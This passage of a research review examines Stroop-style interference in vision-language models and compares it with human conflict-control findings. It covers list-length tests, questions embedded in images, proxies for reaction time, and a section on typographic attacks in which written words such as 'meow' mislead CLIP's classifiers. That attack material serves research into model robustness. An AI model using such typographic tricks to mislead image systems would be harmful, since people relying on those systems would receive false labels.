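The group clearly helps the model name the ink against a conflicting word. It is less clear that it produces the adaptation. If it did, removing it should have brought the two error rates together. Instead, the gap between them grew from 15 to 38 points, although the ratio fell from seven to just under three. Ablation hardly affected answers when the second word was congruent, but colour naming could still be damaged, since a model that reads the word gives the same answer. After ablation the model also sometimes repeated "ink" in place of the second colour, which suggests some wider disruption.

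An earlier abstract of *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, on the NeurIPS website, describes the group as "causally necessary for conflict resolution". Hu's full paper claims only that ablation significantly increases Stroop errors. The results support this claim better, because even after ablation the model correctly named the ink color of about four in ten incongruent words that followed a congruent one.

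*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* reports a conflict signal in a different model, LLaVA-OV-7B. A simple classifier could detect conflict between the model's inputs from activity in its middle layers, and the attention patterns for detecting and resolving conflict diverged at different stages. This resembles the separation in conflict-monitoring theory between noticing conflict and adjusting control. But a classifier can find signals that a model never uses, so the resemblance needs a causal test.

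### The same dispute about people

Psychologists also disagree about whether conflict adaptation reflects control. Exact repeats and learned pairings can imitate it, and so can partial repeats, because people seem to store a display's features together with their response and slow down when only some of them recur. Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche (2015), in *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?*, argue that the usual experiments give people many such regularities to learn that are unrelated to conflict.

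Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, designed a test without these confounds. They used the same six colours as Hu. Each word appeared equally often in its own colour and in one other, and no word or ink colour repeated from one trial to the next. Among 24 students, responses to incongruent items were 121 milliseconds slower than to congruent items after a congruent trial, and 99 milliseconds slower after an incongruent one. In a picture-word task, the differences were 179 and 155 milliseconds. Their first flanker task did not show this reduction, but a later version did.

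Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, found robust effects in two more experiments with similar precautions, which is notable given Schmidt's scepticism. But the effect is fragile. Caisachana Guevara and colleagues ran four experiments with faces and names in which no feature recurred from trial to trial. The congruency effect shrank by 16 and 13 milliseconds in two of them and by about 8 milliseconds in the other two, which was too little to be reliable. The Stroop effect itself was larger and far more dependable, at between 48 and 90 milliseconds in all four.

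Hu's design avoids the two classic confounds. No colour recurs within an image, and a model that starts afresh with each image can't learn during the test that RED usually goes with blue. But neither of these prevents the model's first answer from serving as an example for its later ones.

Varying the strength of the conflict might help distinguish control from copying. *Cognitive control adjustments are dependent on the level of conflict* reports a flanker study of 347 people in three countries, in which the congruency effect shrank steadily as the conflict on the previous trial grew stronger. A similar test for models would fade the lettering of the first word by degrees while keeping it legible. A first answer of "blue" to the word RED is an equally clear example at every level of contrast, so copying predicts a constant benefit, whereas control should produce a larger one when the word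 is harder to ignore.

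## Long word lists and questions written inside the image

Each of Hu's images contained two coloured words. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, put up to forty in one image and asked models to name the ink colour of each. The City University of New York team posted a preprint in March 2025 and published the final paper in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. They conclude that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, lack the executive control that lets people follow an instruction when a stronger habit competes with it.

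People stay about 95 per cent accurate at colour naming in tests that last up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The Russian news site Rambler reports in *Искусственный интеллект провалил классический тест на внимание* that the longest lists given to people had 1,500 words.

### Lists of one to forty words

Patel's team ran the main tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models received an image of 1 to 40 words and either read the words or named their colours. Dolan (2026) describes five kinds of list in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*: congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of Xs. Each string of Xs was as long as one of the colour words, according to heise's *Stroop effect*.

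GPT-4o's accuracy at naming ink colors fell steeply as incongruent lists grew longer. The last column of the table multiplies this accuracy by list length.

| Words in the list | Inks named correctly (%) | Correct answers per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 6.0 |

The figure for twenty words comes from TechRadar, which quotes the paper, and the others come from the journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan gives much lower figures for GPT-4o, 1 per cent at both twenty and forty words. These are probably for incongruent words in mixed lists, where the press release also reports accuracy near zero.

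The greater number of chances to make a mistake cannot alone explain why accuracy falls on longer lists. A model that erred on 9 per cent of words at every length would still score 91 per cent on a list of forty. GPT-4o got roughly five inks right however long the list was. A model that named the first few inks and then started reading the words would produce this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit it less well. It got about 15 inks right in a list of twenty (76 per cent) but only about 10 in a list of forty (24 per cent), so the longer list seems to have made it miss inks that it could otherwise have named.

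The other conditions show that the models were reading the words. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, word reading was near-perfect and accuracy on congruent lists stayed excellent, though Heise mentions a dip on congruent lists at forty words. The asymmetry between word reading and color naming is therefore in the same direction as Stroop's.

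In mixed lists, accuracy on the incongruent words fell to almost zero. A model guessing among eight colours would be right about one time in eight, so a score near zero means it almost always answered with the written word. An early abstract from January 2025, included in Patel, Wang and Fan's *Supplementary Materials* (2025), described a decline "toward chance levels". The published abstract describes a near-total collapse, which fits the mixed lists better.

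Mixed lists may be harder because a congruent word doesn't indicate which task the model is doing. With Hu's two-word images, models made more errors on an incongruent word when it followed a congruent one.

The lists made up only of incongruent words are harder to reconcile with Hu's result. Every word after the first follows a conflict, so if conflict strengthened control over the next answer, accuracy should hold steady or improve through the list. The abstract instead describes "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". Whatever helped Hu's models with the second word may not last for forty words, or may not apply to GPT-4o and Claude.

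### What the rows of X rule out

Patel told Dolan that accuracy on the rows of X was nearly perfect, and according to heise this was the only condition in which the models were completely correct. These rows require the same counting, locating and colour naming as the word lists, so the models' failures on long lists probably don't come from losing their place, skipping words or misreading the colour of small letters.

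Rows of X also differ from words in giving the models nothing to copy out. Models get a lot of practice at transcribing text from images, so a grid or column of forty real words may prompt them to transcribe it whatever the words mean. The office words can test this, because they should have caused as much trouble as the colour words if transcription were the whole problem. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, the paper reports that both models did worse on incongruent lists than on congruent and neutral ones. If that holds for the office words as well as the Xs, much of the failure comes from words that name competing colours.

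These controls leave the cause of the length effect open. As a model works through a list, its earlier answers become part of its input, so reading one word instead of naming its colour may make the same mistake more likely on the next. People don't have their earlier mistakes in front of them in the same way. An experimenter could test this by showing a model the full forty-word image and asking for the colour of a single word, such as the thirtieth. If the model did well, that would suggest the length effect comes from the run of answers rather than the amount of lettering in the image.

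### A model that recognised the test

On 10 January 2025, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words without any instructions. The model identified it as a Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a task's structure is not enough to engage the mechanisms for resolving conflict.

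The example is a single conversation. With seven correct answers out of ten, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. That range includes the 76 per cent it scored on twenty-word lists when told what to do, so the example can't show whether recognising the test helped. People also experience interference when they recognise the task, although they nearly always name the right colour.

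### From five models to an architecture

TechRadar quotes Patel and colleagues as calling the limitation "inherent to the architectural constraints of transformer-based LLMs". Patel's explanation to Dolan was that human control gives a goal priority from the outset and inhibits the stronger response, whereas a transformer's attention can only give that response less weight. He calls these hard and soft constraints, respectively.

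Human control doesn't seem to be an entirely hard constraint either, since there would be no Stroop effect if people could fully inhibit the word. The instruction in Cohen's network is also a soft constraint, yet the network gives the right answer. The difference to explain is that the models' control weakened as the list grew.

Attention could weaken in this way, because the weights that an attention head gives to its input have to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives the instruction a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. After the softmax, the instruction has a weight of

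$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of other tokens. With 20 other tokens the weight is 50 per cent, and with 200 it is only 9 per cent. But a head that learned to give the instruction a score of 8 would still assign it 94 per cent with 200 other tokens. The numbers are invented, and a real model has many heads and layers. They show that a transformer can lose hold of an instruction as its input grows, but not that it must.

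The results suggest that training or some other difference between models matters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both transformers, yet at twenty words one named 22 per cent of the inks and the other 76 per cent. Patel also told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though he expects them to gain a task-specific skill "through sheer exposure" rather than a general form of control. This distinction is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If training can remove the failure, the architecture doesn't prevent a transformer from doing the Stroop task. It might still prevent general control, but testing that would require training a model on long Stroop lists and then measuring it on quite different conflicts.

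Hou and colleagues tested another kind of inhibition with a written go/no-go task, in which the right response to certain items is to hold back. None of their nine models with at least 27 billion parameters responded when it should not have, while people did so 21.4 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence against a general inability to withhold a response, because a written version removes the time pressure that leads people to slip.

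According to TechRadar, commenters on Reddit complained that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were out of date by the time the paper appeared. The team had also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample in September 2025 and found only "slight" improvements, which extends the finding by one generation of models. Those tests are now a year old too, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the list-length result or a test of it on models released since mid-2026.

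GPT-5 could do the task perfectly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running a program. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their eyes to avoid reading the word. He is surely right about code, since a program that checks the colour of pixels has no conflict to resolve. He makes the same objection to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but this objection is weaker because the word remains in the model's input. Reasoning in steps is also the closest a model comes to taking more time, which is how people cope with incongruent items, and Wang, Li and colleagues credit added computation with resolving such conflicts.

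### Drawing the question into the picture

Patel's team made the task harder by adding words. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text*, kept to one coloured word but put the question inside the image. In an ordinary Stroop test, the user types the question and the image contains only the word. Their version, Embedded Stroop, adds "What color is the text?" to the image in black letters on white, and the typed prompt is only "Please answer the question in the picture". The image encoder therefore has to process the instruction as well as the word that conflicts with it.

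Zhao and colleagues first posted the study in November 2025. A later revision covers 16 models, and they tested the commercial ones in April and May 2026. The colours come from a list of 59 names, ranging from ordinary ones such as red and teal to unusual ones such as denim and glaucous. They chose 400 pairs of colours, using one as the word and the other as the ink. Half were "easy" pairs and half were "hard" pairs, in which the two colours look more alike.

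Each answer falls into one of three groups, depending on whether it names the ink, the word or neither. The grouping is useful because a model that can't tell denim from another blue will make many mistakes that have nothing to do with reading. The table shows the results for eight of the models on the 200 hard pairs.

| Model | Ink named, question typed (%) | Ink named, question in image (%) | Word named, question typed (%) | Word named, question in image (%) |
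|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 7.0 | 5.5 | 34.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 78.5 |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 7.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 83.5 |

Moving the question into the image made every model name the word more often. Across the 15 models in the full list, the average rate rose from about 9 to 50 per cent. Most of the increase came from the open-source models, which went from 6 to 64 per cent, while the commercial ones went from 14 to 29 per cent.

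The models almost never named the ink in either version, mainly because only the exact name out of 59 counted as correct. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B named only about a tenth of plain colour patches correctly from that list, but 100 and 91 per cent when choosing from eleven basic colours. Zhao and colleagues therefore also grouped the 59 colours into eleven families and rescored the pairs whose word and ink belonged to different families. Under this scoring, with the question in the image, the models named the ink's family 38.4 per cent of the time and the word's family 21.6 per cent.

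That second figure is hard to reconcile with the 50 per cent average on the hard pairs. The exact-name figure for these different-family pairs is lower still, at 19.0 per cent. Different-family pairs make up 83 per cent of the samples, so excluding the rest could not lower the average that much. The effect has the same direction in every model, but its overall size is uncertain.

### Is the word winning, or is the question unclear?

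To check whether models answered with the word simply because they were poor at naming colours, the team selected images for which a model had named the ink correctly when the question was typed, then looked at its answers to the same images with the question drawn in. Pooled over five open models, 94 of the 181 answers (51.9 per cent, with an interval from 35.4 to 66.8 per cent) now named the word. With only 181 answers, the evidence is good but not extensive.

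The five models also failed in different ways. InternVL3.5 and Qianfan-VL-8B mostly switched to answering with the word. Qwen3-VL-8B named the ink in 2 of its 36 selected images, the word in 6, and something else in the other 28. Moving the question evidently disrupted this model, but usually not by making it read out the colour word.

The phrase "the text" is one likely source of errors. The picture contains one piece of text when the user types the question, but two when the question is part of the picture, and the question itself is black. A model could therefore reasonably answer "black", which would count as an error because black is not among the 59 colours. The low rate of word answers in the typed version, which Zhao and colleagues take as proof that models understand the question, proves this only for pictures with one piece of text.

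The layout may also suggest an answer. An image that contains "What color is the text?" and the word BRONZE looks a little like a question with its answer written next to it. Models could copy BRONZE for that reason, even if they have no general tendency to let reading override colour. Models answered with the word less often when a quarter of it was masked or when it was flipped, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the word becoming harder to read. That would also make it harder to copy as an answer, so the result fits both explanations.

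A version of Gemini 3 Flash that writes out its reasoning behaved similarly to Claude. With part of the word masked, it recognised the image as a Stroop trap but was still misled by the visible part of the word. Warning Qwen3-VL-8B with a prompt that described the Stroop mechanism reduced its word answers on the easy pairs from 44.5 to 4.0 per cent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent. Other wrong colours replaced nearly all of the lost word answers. The warning mostly stopped the model from repeating the word but did little to help it name the ink correctly, at least under such strict scoring.

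Zhao and colleagues argue that the steady improvement of newer models on ordinary Stroop images in earlier research may not reflect real control over interference, because the same models fail when the question moves into the picture. The scores do show that a good result with a typed question is a poor guide to performance with a question in the image. But it is too early to blame a lack of control, because moving the question into the image also makes it less clear which text the question refers to. Putting the question in both the prompt and the image would help, since the picture would still contain the extra text but the model would no longer have to find its instructions there. Asking for the colour of "the word below this line" would also help.

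## Comparing people and models by speed, errors and form of answer

Most comparisons so far have been between people's delays and models' error rates. People make more mistakes on incongruent items, but they still got 92.5 per cent of them right in the data Hou's group used. The delay is more striking, at about a tenth of a second per word for Duthoo's students and almost half a second for Stroop's. CLIP named the wrong colour for about four in five incongruent words, and it does the same calculations for every image, no matter how hard people find the image.

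### Trading time for accuracy

People can answer more accurately by taking more time, so speed and error rate are hard to interpret separately. Stroop's students had to correct their mistakes, so errors increased their completion times. Under a response deadline, people make more errors because they can't take extra time. In forced-response experiments, for example, they briefly follow the distractor before they recover. Hurried people's answers therefore resemble CLIP's more than careful people's do, but CLIP doesn't produce a later answer that could correct the first.

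Some networks can either answer early or keep computing. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) used such a network, with classifiers attached at several depths, and compared it with people on small photographs with added noise. The network was far better at the task (people's efficiency was 0.6 per cent of the network's), so the researchers had to adjust the noise until both were in the same range of accuracy. The network's accuracy then depended on the number of calculations much as people's accuracy depended on duration.

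The classifiers that Hufe's group trained on each layer of CLIP's image encoder allow a rough comparison of timing for photographs with a misleading word. If layer depth stands in for time, information about the word appears later than information about the object, the reverse of the order in hurried people. This is a hint at most, because depth is not time and a classifier only detects what information a layer contains.

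### What could stand in for reaction time

The simplest substitute for a contrastive model is the margin between the right caption and its best rival:

$$m = s_{\text{correct}} - \max_{k \neq \text{correct}} s_k.$$

The margin is positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it does not. Suppose two models see the word TABLE in red ink and then GREEN in red ink, with these invented margins for the answer "red".

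| Image | Model A: margin | Model A: answer | Model B: margin | Model B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABLE in red ink | +0.03 | red | +0.10 | red |
| GREEN in red ink | −0.05 | green | +0.02 | red |

The conflicting word lowers each model's margin by 0.08, but an error count would show severe interference in A and none in B. Margins also handle ties. Teker and colleagues found ties between word and ink captions on 26 of 500 nonword images with SigLIP 2. Their stated rule settles exact ties in favour of the word, whereas a margin would record them as zero.

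A model can be very confident in the wrong answer, so high confidence alone doesn't show that an item was easy. If CLIP gives "green" 95 per cent for GREEN in red ink, treating that confidence as equivalent to a fast response would be misleading. The comparison is also difficult because psychologists usually time correct responses, and CLIP gives few of those on incongruent items.

Human data do link uncertainty with slowness. *Synthesizing Images* is a study of digit images that people find ambiguous; *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) measures the spread of people's judgments by their entropy,

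$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when two answers split people evenly. Entropy and response time had a rank correlation of 0.55. The same formula gives 0.29 for a model that puts 95 per cent on one caption and 5 on another. But the study's entropy came from people, so it does not establish that a model's entropy predicts human delays.

For generative models, the natural equivalent of response time is the probability of the correct colour as the next token, which Hu used for pairs of words. If conflicting text lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the most likely answer stays the same, but the drop shows the interference. Teker and colleagues suggest looking for Stroop-like "slow-downs" in token probabilities but leave that to later work.

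The length of a model's reasoning is the measure closest to actual time, since each extra token takes time to produce and the number of tokens can vary from image to image. It also fits the view of Wang and colleagues that the congruency effect measures how much computation is needed to control interference. An experimenter would count the tokens before correct answers on congruent, neutral and incongruent images. But reasoning can also be longer for reasons other than difficulty. For example, a model that recognises a Stroop test, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, may add a paragraph about John Ridley Stroop, and the extra tokens would be mistaken for a sign of difficulty.

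A model whose computing time varies between images may still not match people's response times closely. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares the time a network used on small photographs with the time people took to click one of ten labels around each photograph. People's median times were mostly one to two seconds, of which perhaps a second was spent finding the label and moving the mouse. Among the fastest 60 per cent of images, the rank correlation was 0.15, which is clearly positive but leaves nearly all the variation unexplained.

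### A model that gathers evidence

The visual accumulator model combines an image network with a simple model of how people make decisions, so it produces response times directly. Its developers used records from Lost in Migration, a flanker game on the brain-training site Lumosity. The player sees several arrow-shaped birds and presses the arrow key that matches the direction of the central one, whichever way the others face.

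A seven-layer image network turns each picture into four numbers, one per direction. Each number sets the average speed of a counter, and the counters race towards a threshold. The first to arrive determines both the answer and the time:

$$RT = t_0 + \frac{b - a}{d}.$$

Here $b$ is the threshold, $a$ is the winning counter's starting point, $d$ is its speed on that trial, and $t_0$ is the time for seeing the picture and pressing the key. The speeds vary randomly around the averages from the image network, with a standard deviation of 1. The starting points also vary.

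Suppose $t_0$ is 0.3 seconds, the threshold is 2 and every counter starts at 0.5. If the right direction has an average speed of 3 on a congruent picture, the typical response takes 0.3 + 1.5/3 = 0.8 seconds. If conflicting birds lower that speed to 2.5, it takes 0.9 seconds. If the conflicting direction also has an average speed of −0.5, compared with −1.5 for the other wrong directions, random variation will make it reach the threshold before the right one in one or two trials in a hundred. The same race therefore produces both a delay and a few errors, as in people.

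The developers fitted a separate model to each of 75 players, aged 23 to 87, using 25,000 trials per person. On pictures not used for fitting, the models' average times correlated with the players' at 0.99 and their accuracy at 0.91. The extra time on incongruent pictures correlated at 0.77 and the extra errors at 0.92. Responses also slowed from about age 50 in both the players and their models.

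When the same image networks were trained only to give the right direction, without any human data, they showed no congruency effect in accuracy. But their confidence was lower on incongruent pictures, by about one standard deviation of the differences between networks. This is good evidence for using margins or probabilities as a measure, because the interference affected confidence but not the number of errors. It also suggests that a system can learn a conflict task without acquiring human-like errors.

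Unexpectedly, fitted networks that retained more information about the surrounding birds did not generally make more errors. The angle between the directions in which a network represented the central bird and the surrounding birds predicted errors better. Interference was smaller when the two directions were closer to right angles. Teker's team compared the lengths of CLIP's word and ink vectors and the angles within each group, but the angle between the vector for the word RED and the one for red ink may matter as much. In the fitted networks, the angle did not predict delays, so errors and delays may have partly separate causes even within one model.

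On incongruent pictures, players were less accurate when they answered fast, which is the pattern a deadline exposes, but the models were more accurate on their fast answers. The developers attribute this to the image network, which sets the speeds once, whereas human attention probably narrows onto the central bird as the trial goes on.

CLIP has no counters, no threshold and no parameters fitted to people's response times. These would be easy to add, for example by letting each caption's similarity set the speed of a counter. The image part of the visual accumulator model, like CLIP, does a fixed amount of work per picture, and all the variation in its response times comes from the race between counters. But the combined system would still be wrong for Stroop images, because the written word would usually have the fastest counter. The system would name the word quickly, whereas a person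 names the ink slowly. CLIP mainly lacks an ink signal stronger than its word signal, and adding counters would not provide one.

### Attacks that work without captions

CLIP usually answers by choosing a piece of text, which may itself favour written words. If the translation account of human interference carries over, the ink colour is at a disadvantage because it has to be translated into words to match a caption. The parallel is loose, since images and captions pass through different encoders, but the "zarp" experiment showed that CLIP readily matches one spelling with another.

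The linear probes in the 2021 attacks avoid this problem. A probe has one set of weights $w_k$ for each category $k$, learned from labelled photographs, and picks the category with the highest $w_k \cdot x + c_k$, where $x$ is the image encoder's output and $c_k$ is a constant. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the probe labelled 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly without added text. Writing "meow" on them made it label 46.5 per cent as Siamese cats.

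"Meow", "trash" (for waste containers) and a row of dollar signs (for piggy banks) are not category names, and the probe has no text encoder that could have linked them to the objects. This is some of the best evidence that CLIP's image encoder already captures part of the meaning of written words. It is also evidence against blaming typographic attacks entirely on the form of the answer.

The success rates describe the effect of strong attacks, not of an average word, because the team selected the text. It found these three attacks by looking for neurons that respond both to a kind of object and to certain text, and found others by searching short category names for ones that worked. A probe trained on photographs may also have linked the word "trash" to bins because it appears on them, regardless of its meaning, though this is a poor explanation for "meow". No one applied the probes to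 ink colour.

### The missing test with colour patches

The closest equivalent to pointing at a patch would be a test that compares images only with other images. For example, it could measure which of several candidate images has the embedding most similar to that of an image of the word GREEN in red ink.

| Candidates | Right answer | Closest human task | Uses the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
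| captions naming ink colours | "red" | naming the ink aloud | yes |
| plain colour patches | the red patch | pointing to the patch that matches the ink | no |
| colour words printed in grey | GREEN | finding the same word in another ink | no |

Teker and colleagues compared pictures only within each set, so they did not measure whether GREEN in red ink lies closer to plain red or to plain green, though they had all the pictures needed to do so.

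In that comparison, the green patch contains no lettering, so the word GREEN can make the image more similar to it only if the encoder represents the written word and the visible colour partly in the same way, as the neuron for yellow does. If the image is much more similar to the red patch, the captions probably account for much of CLIP's failure to name inks. If it is more similar to the green patch, the confusion lies in the image encoder, and changing the answer format will not remove it.

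The candidates must be of the same kind. Pictures of text resemble each other simply because they are pictures of text. In the 2021 article, images of two different words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 until the researchers subtracted the average embedding of 10,000 printed words. A raw comparison between a red patch and a printed RED would mostly measure this general likeness. Comparing two patches avoids most of the problem. Write each patch's embedding as a common part $g$ plus a part of its own, $p_{\text{red}} = g + q_{\text{red}}$ and $p_{\text{green}} = g + q_{\text{green}}$. If all embeddings have length 1, then

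$$x \cdot p_{\text{red}} - x \cdot p_{\text{green}} = x \cdot (q_{\text{red}} - q_{\text{green}}),$$

and whatever the patches share drops out.

The test would also need neutral words in coloured ink. CLIP might still fail, since it was poor at matching images by colour in Hsieh's experiment, which involved no text. A second version would train a linear probe on plain colour patches and then give it coloured words, to test whether the model encodes the colour of letters in the same way as the colour of surfaces.

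### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). A baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands. Psychologists discovered that infants know this by showing them objects that seemed to float, which they stared at for longer. Firestone argues that experimenters should make similar allowances for machines before they conclude that a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in ability.

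In the human Stroop effect, a student who says "red" when shown blue letters can still see blue. CLIP's errors likewise don't necessarily mean that it can't detect the ink color, since it named the ink of most scrambled nonwords correctly.

Firestone recommends three kinds of adjustment, all useful here. The first is to give machines human limits. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a network receives the whole picture at the same resolution. A note beside an apple may be a blur to someone looking at the apple, so a fairer typographic attack might blur the picture away from a chosen point. Elsayed and colleagues did something similar by putting a model of the retina in front of several networks. Image changes that fooled those networks also fooled people who saw the images only briefly.

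The second adjustment is to test people under limits like the model's. Zhou and Firestone showed people noise-like patterns that a network had given labels such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the network's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. For Stroop images, this would mean brief displays, a deadline and a fixed list of answers. Firestone notes that a network that processes an image in a single forward pass may correspond better to fast early vision than to deliberate judgment, so people answering under time pressure may be the right comparison for CLIP.

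The third is to fit the task to each participant, human or machine. Here that means choosing words and colours so that each participant can tell the words apart as easily as the colours, which Melara and Algom already require for people.

Some differences remain even so. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people learned from about six examples and the best network tested had not learned from a million. It is unclear whether CLIP's failure on ink colour is a difference of this kind, because the patch test has not been run. The wording of the question affects generative models such as Qwen2-VL so much that their failures look more like limits on performance. Teker's team ruled out formatting errors as an explanation, because all of Qwen2-VL's answers were a single colour word, as required.

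Later work extends the idea to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model unable to answer in the required format may still reveal what it knows in the probabilities it gives to alternative answers. This is another reason to measure those probabilities in Stroop tests. The paper also warns against "anthropocentric bias", or dismissing an ability because the system does not show it in a human way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines both the answers that people and models gave to visual puzzles and the rules they gave for those answers. It had no rules from people for the puzzles they got wrong, a weakness that Stroop experimenters would share.

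*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". Success must not be a coincidence, so perfect scores on congruent images are not evidence of colour naming. The "tries" condition is harder to apply, because a generative model has an instruction to follow but CLIP only scores captions.

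There seem to be no published results from people and models on the same photographs with misleading words. Such an experiment could check whether both fail on the same images, but it would need the deadline. If two systems are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images, and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

$$c = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

When unhurried people are 92.5 per cent accurate and a model is 20 per cent accurate, the agreement expected by chance, $c$, is 24.5 per cent and the highest possible agreement is 27.5 per cent, which leaves almost no room to detect shared errors. If a deadline lowers people's accuracy to 30 per cent, chance agreement is 62 per cent and the maximum is 90 per cent, which leaves more room.
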